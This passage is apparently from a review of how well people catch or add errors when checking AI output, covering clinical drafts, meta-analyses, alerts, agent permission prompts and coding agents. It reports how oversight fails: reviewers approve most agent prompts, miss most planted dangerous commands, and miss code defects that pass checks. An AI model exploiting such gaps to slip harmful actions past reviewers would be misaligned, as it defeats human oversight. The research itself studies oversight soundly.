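The physicians made the drafts more concise and slightly less complete, which looks like a deliberate trade-off. The edited drafts also scored lower for correctness, which is more worrying because no one would intend that. For patients who had also seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones.

These differences may not be real, however. The raters saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognize it. When Song and colleagues used only each rater's first evaluation of a case, editing still made the notes more concise but did not significantly change the other scores. The raters also agreed less about correctness than about anything else. In the full analysis, the edited notes scored higher on all four measures than notes the physicians wrote alone, so even if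 editing slightly harmed the drafts, the physicians still ended up with better notes.

Editing improved the result in another comparison. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which specialists rated answers to common questions about the retina from several AI systems, from experts, and from experts working with GPT-4. The experts who used GPT-4 scored highest for the quality of information and reported spending less time than when they wrote answers from scratch. The experts were answering questions in their own field and had time to think about each one.

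### How often researchers count added errors

Researchers rarely count the errors that clinicians add when they edit AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Those that studied how clinicians used and edited the drafts commonly measured edit distance (the amount of text changed) and message length. The earlier review by Hu and colleagues lists the outcome measures of 23 studies, and for at least 20 of them it lists no count of errors added by clinicians. Many of these studies tested only unedited drafts, so they had no edits to check.

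Yet clinicians edit most of the drafts they use. In pilots with real patients, Guo and colleagues report, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they sent. Hu and colleagues describe a hospital system where clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, including only 2.6% that they used with little or no editing. Ratings of the raw drafts are therefore a poor measure of the messages that patients receive.

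The studies of clinical notes have similar gaps. Taylor and colleagues had physicians look for errors in the drafts but not in the notes they signed. Song and colleagues audited the drafts but checked the edited notes only for the invented splint. They found six omissions in the drafts and compared them with the physicians' handwritten notes. Because 58% of those notes left out the same item, they took this as a sign that the missing details weren't critical. They didn't report whether the physicians added the missing details when editing the drafts.

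Labor is probably one reason for this. A computer can compare two versions of a text instantly, but finding a new error requires someone to check the finished text against the recording or the patient's chart. Even careful readers miss some errors. When two of Zhou and colleagues' annotators independently marked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

That team had already done most of the work needed to count the errors people added. Its annotators marked every error in all three versions of each note, so the researchers could have matched the errors across versions and picked out those that first appeared after a person's edit. Their list of error types includes spelling mistakes that transcriptionists made while correcting the software's text, such as "we counseled hom". But the published results combine these mistakes with other kinds of error and give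 only totals for each version, so the number that people added remains unknown.

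## Why the results differ from field to field

Doctors dismiss about 80% of the drug-interaction alerts they see, while users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. People who edited an agent's plans spoiled more of them than they fully repaired, but people who edited machine translations corrected far more passages than they damaged. These studies differed in their people, tasks and systems, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the results. Analyses that pool experiments from many fields can help identify it, as can experiments that change one condition and keep the task the same.

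### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

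Combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options and raised it by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Combining them raised performance by 0.46 where people were better and lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better.

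The loss of 0.54 is the most relevant of these figures for deciding whether people should review an AI's work. In those experiments the AI alone did better than people alone, so on average its answers got worse when people had the final say. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so it can't explain the difference. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong bird labels. On hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, so people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right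 answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. The same three researchers have since built a version of their analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Without the outliers, they fell 0.20 short. *AutoAnalysis* gives no sign that this loss is fading. That had seemed possible because the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its experiments from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

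In the new analysis, the AI was well ahead of people on decisions but about level with them on creative work, so the earlier contrast between deciding and creating may partly reflect how the AI's ability compared with people's. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured people with and without it, so most research on people working with generative AI can't show whether the person improved the AI's work. The analysis pipeline may also have introduced mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

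Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can help clinicians, but that a clinician working with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

### The fields side by side

| Kind of step | Usual human response | Errors caught | Errors added | Quality of evidence |
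| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication alerts | Override about 80% of interaction alerts | Disputed: experts judged between 0% and 95% of interaction-alert overrides appropriate | Not measured | Large hospital logs, but little data on harm to patients |
| Diagnosis | Often follow the AI, even when it is wrong | 58% of wrong heart-sound answers; roughly half of wrong skin diagnoses | 10–20% of right heart-sound answers; roughly 10% of right skin diagnoses | Small experiments, some with an AI made unreliable on purpose |
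| Agent actions | Approve 97% of prompts | 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Not measured | One large test, run by the agent's developer |
| Agent plans | 86% of people edited at least one of six plans | About 4% of flawed plans fully repaired | About 11% of perfect plans spoiled | One experiment with an old model; both rates are estimates |
| Forecasts | Adjust, often upward | No repair rate; forecasts improve for just over half of products | No damage rate; upward changes are more likely to do harm | Large company datasets; two field experiments on profit with opposite results |
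| Bail | Override 18% of recommendations | Not measured separately | Not measured separately; on balance, misconduct rose by 2.4 percentage points | 37,855 cases with nearly random assignment of judges, all from one city |
| Clinical drafts | Edit most of the drafts they use | At most 35% of doctors caught each planted error in replies | Not measured | One simulation with 20 doctors; field studies mostly count edits |

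Added errors have the least data of any outcome, and pooled results don't fill the gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that working with a language model improved clinicians' documentation but that factual error rates remained high, at about 26–36%. Such an overall rate doesn't separate errors already in a draft from errors that someone added to it.

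### How often the system is wrong

If the break-even rule is right, the same people should improve a system's answers where it is often wrong and worsen them where it is rarely wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested something close to this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the statements rated 95% likely were true. Someone who followed the AI would therefore misjudge about 5% of those statements, but about 45% of the ones rated 55% likely.

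In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues using GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, people did significantly worse than the AI on cases where it was confident but improved results where it was unsure. The best arrangement let the AI decide the confident cases alone and sent the rest to people. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, the best arrangement would still send a substantial but much smaller share of cases to people and would barely beat the AI working alone.

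People may also review differently when they know how good the system is. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to judge job applications and told them how accurate their AI was, which was about 85% for some and about 75% for others. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often. Their decisions were no more accurate, and were significantly less accurate on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence.

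Fixed repair and damage rates can't produce that result unless people ignore the AI. A reviewer who repairs 50% of errors and damages 5% of right answers would end up 88% right with the better system and 84% with the worse one. The two results would be equal only if her repair rate with the better system fell to 20%. So the recruiters must have reviewed the better AI's advice less well. But the comparison included only 81 recruiters, and the difference wasn't significant when measured by the simple count of right and wrong decisions.

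A better system may lower the damage rate as well. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), as targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms. In one version, where 10% of items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. If reviewers treat errors the same way, their repair and damage rates would both fall as the system improves.

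With alerts, the share that are false seems to matter more than the system's overall error rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images with help from a detector. The detector was correct on 83% of images in both settings, but it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine in one setting and 24% in the other, where it missed fewer mines.

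People often ignore alarms after many false ones, but these participants didn't. Those who hadn't been told about the change reported more mines when the detector gave more false alarms. Half of the images contained a mine, so 79% of the detector's alerts were true even in the setting with more false alarms. In the earlier example of prescribing software, only 8% of the alerts were true.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds in both the more reliable and the less reliable condition. A hospital that halves its false alerts therefore can't count on doctors to start heeding the remaining alerts.

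### Whether the person knows something the system doesn't

The bird and hotel experiments suggest that a person's ability matters, but they also differ in subject. Two other studies avoid this problem by comparing people or items within a single task. Merchants who overrode a tool's decisions about which car parts to drop did better than the tool on products with growing sales and worse on established ones. Subject experts who edited scientific translations repaired about 72% of the faulty passages, compared with 54% for translators and linguists. That study did not assign expertise at random, however, so the experts may have done better partly because they cared more about texts in their own field.

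Knowing more than the system isn't enough if people overrate what they know. The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but put too much weight on their own impressions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of the wrong answers to this and other mistakes in combining the two. Most of the bail judges also did worse than the algorithm, even though they had facts it didn't use.

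Experience can raise both the repair rate and the damage rate. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who described themselves as experienced did better than the others with the 75% AI. They did worse than the others with the 85% AI, and worse still with a third system that was always right. They were more willing to depart from the advice, which helped only when the advice was often wrong. This could explain why a confident expert improves one system's results and worsens another's, although recruiters' ratings of their own experience are a rough measure of skill.

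### How quickly and clearly errors show

Some errors produce a visible sign, such as a failed check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

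This is the most direct test of the effect of visibility, because the same people faced both kinds of defect. The result may also help explain why people miss omissions in clinical notes and dangerous commands, neither of which gives such a signal.

How the system presents its work can also hide errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI-generated answers against a source document. People who saw a language model's explanation alongside the document relied on the answers more, and detected errors less well, than people who had only the document.

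People can still learn when to trust an AI system from errors that show up later. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. In experiments with such feedback, people working with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than whichever of the two did better alone, and in those without it they did 0.17 worse. When the AI also explained its answers, they did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it.

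Only the last of these four figures is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

Feedback doesn't guarantee learning. Demand planners find out what sold and still raise forecasts too far, and the physicians who saw every patient's outcome kept believing that a useless drug worked.

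### How many items people review, and how fast

A doctor may see thousands of alerts a year, while a laboratory participant may judge eight answers in an hour. This difference in volume might explain the difference in vigilance, though the evidence from within single tasks is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, but in both cases the people with more to review may have differed from the others in other ways.

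The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on the second half of the applications they reviewed than on the first, with little change in accuracy. They may have become both more tired and more efficient. But they had only an hour's work, which is a weak test of fatigue.

The experiment with pathologists is a better test of time pressure, because the researchers imposed it. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but no more common. Outside the laboratory, people may respond to a deadline by not checking at all. Several of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake.

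Having more items to check probably makes review worse, but that can't explain most of the differences in the table, since most testers missed the dangerous command even when it came early. A better test would randomly assign reviewers either ten items or 200, with the same share of errors in each set.

### What a wrong decision costs the reviewer

Doctors override alerts and programmers approve commands at high rates, and both choices let them get on with their work. The doctor keeps the order she has just written, and the programmer keeps the agent running. Heeding the alert or refusing the command means more work immediately, while any harm from a mistake comes later and often falls on someone else.

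Changing the effort or personal risk involved in a response changes how often people choose it. Having to justify an override reduced unnecessary repeat CT scans, and bail judges facing re-election followed more of the recommendations to jail just before the vote. The judges are a particularly useful case because the same people made the same kind of decision before and after the election.

Changing the consequences of errors doesn't necessarily make people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Misconduct hardly changed when the judges became stricter. Similarly, in the search for mines, uninformed participants reported more mines with one detector setting than with the other but were about equally accurate overall. In both cases, people may mainly have made fewer errors of one kind and more of another.

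Researchers have rarely tested whether holding reviewers responsible makes them more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that papers often discussed accountability but seldom evaluated it. Reminders of responsibility made no significant difference in the hiring experiment, but a reviewer faces no penalty for ignoring a reminder. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if reviewers' pay or licences depended on the errors they let through.
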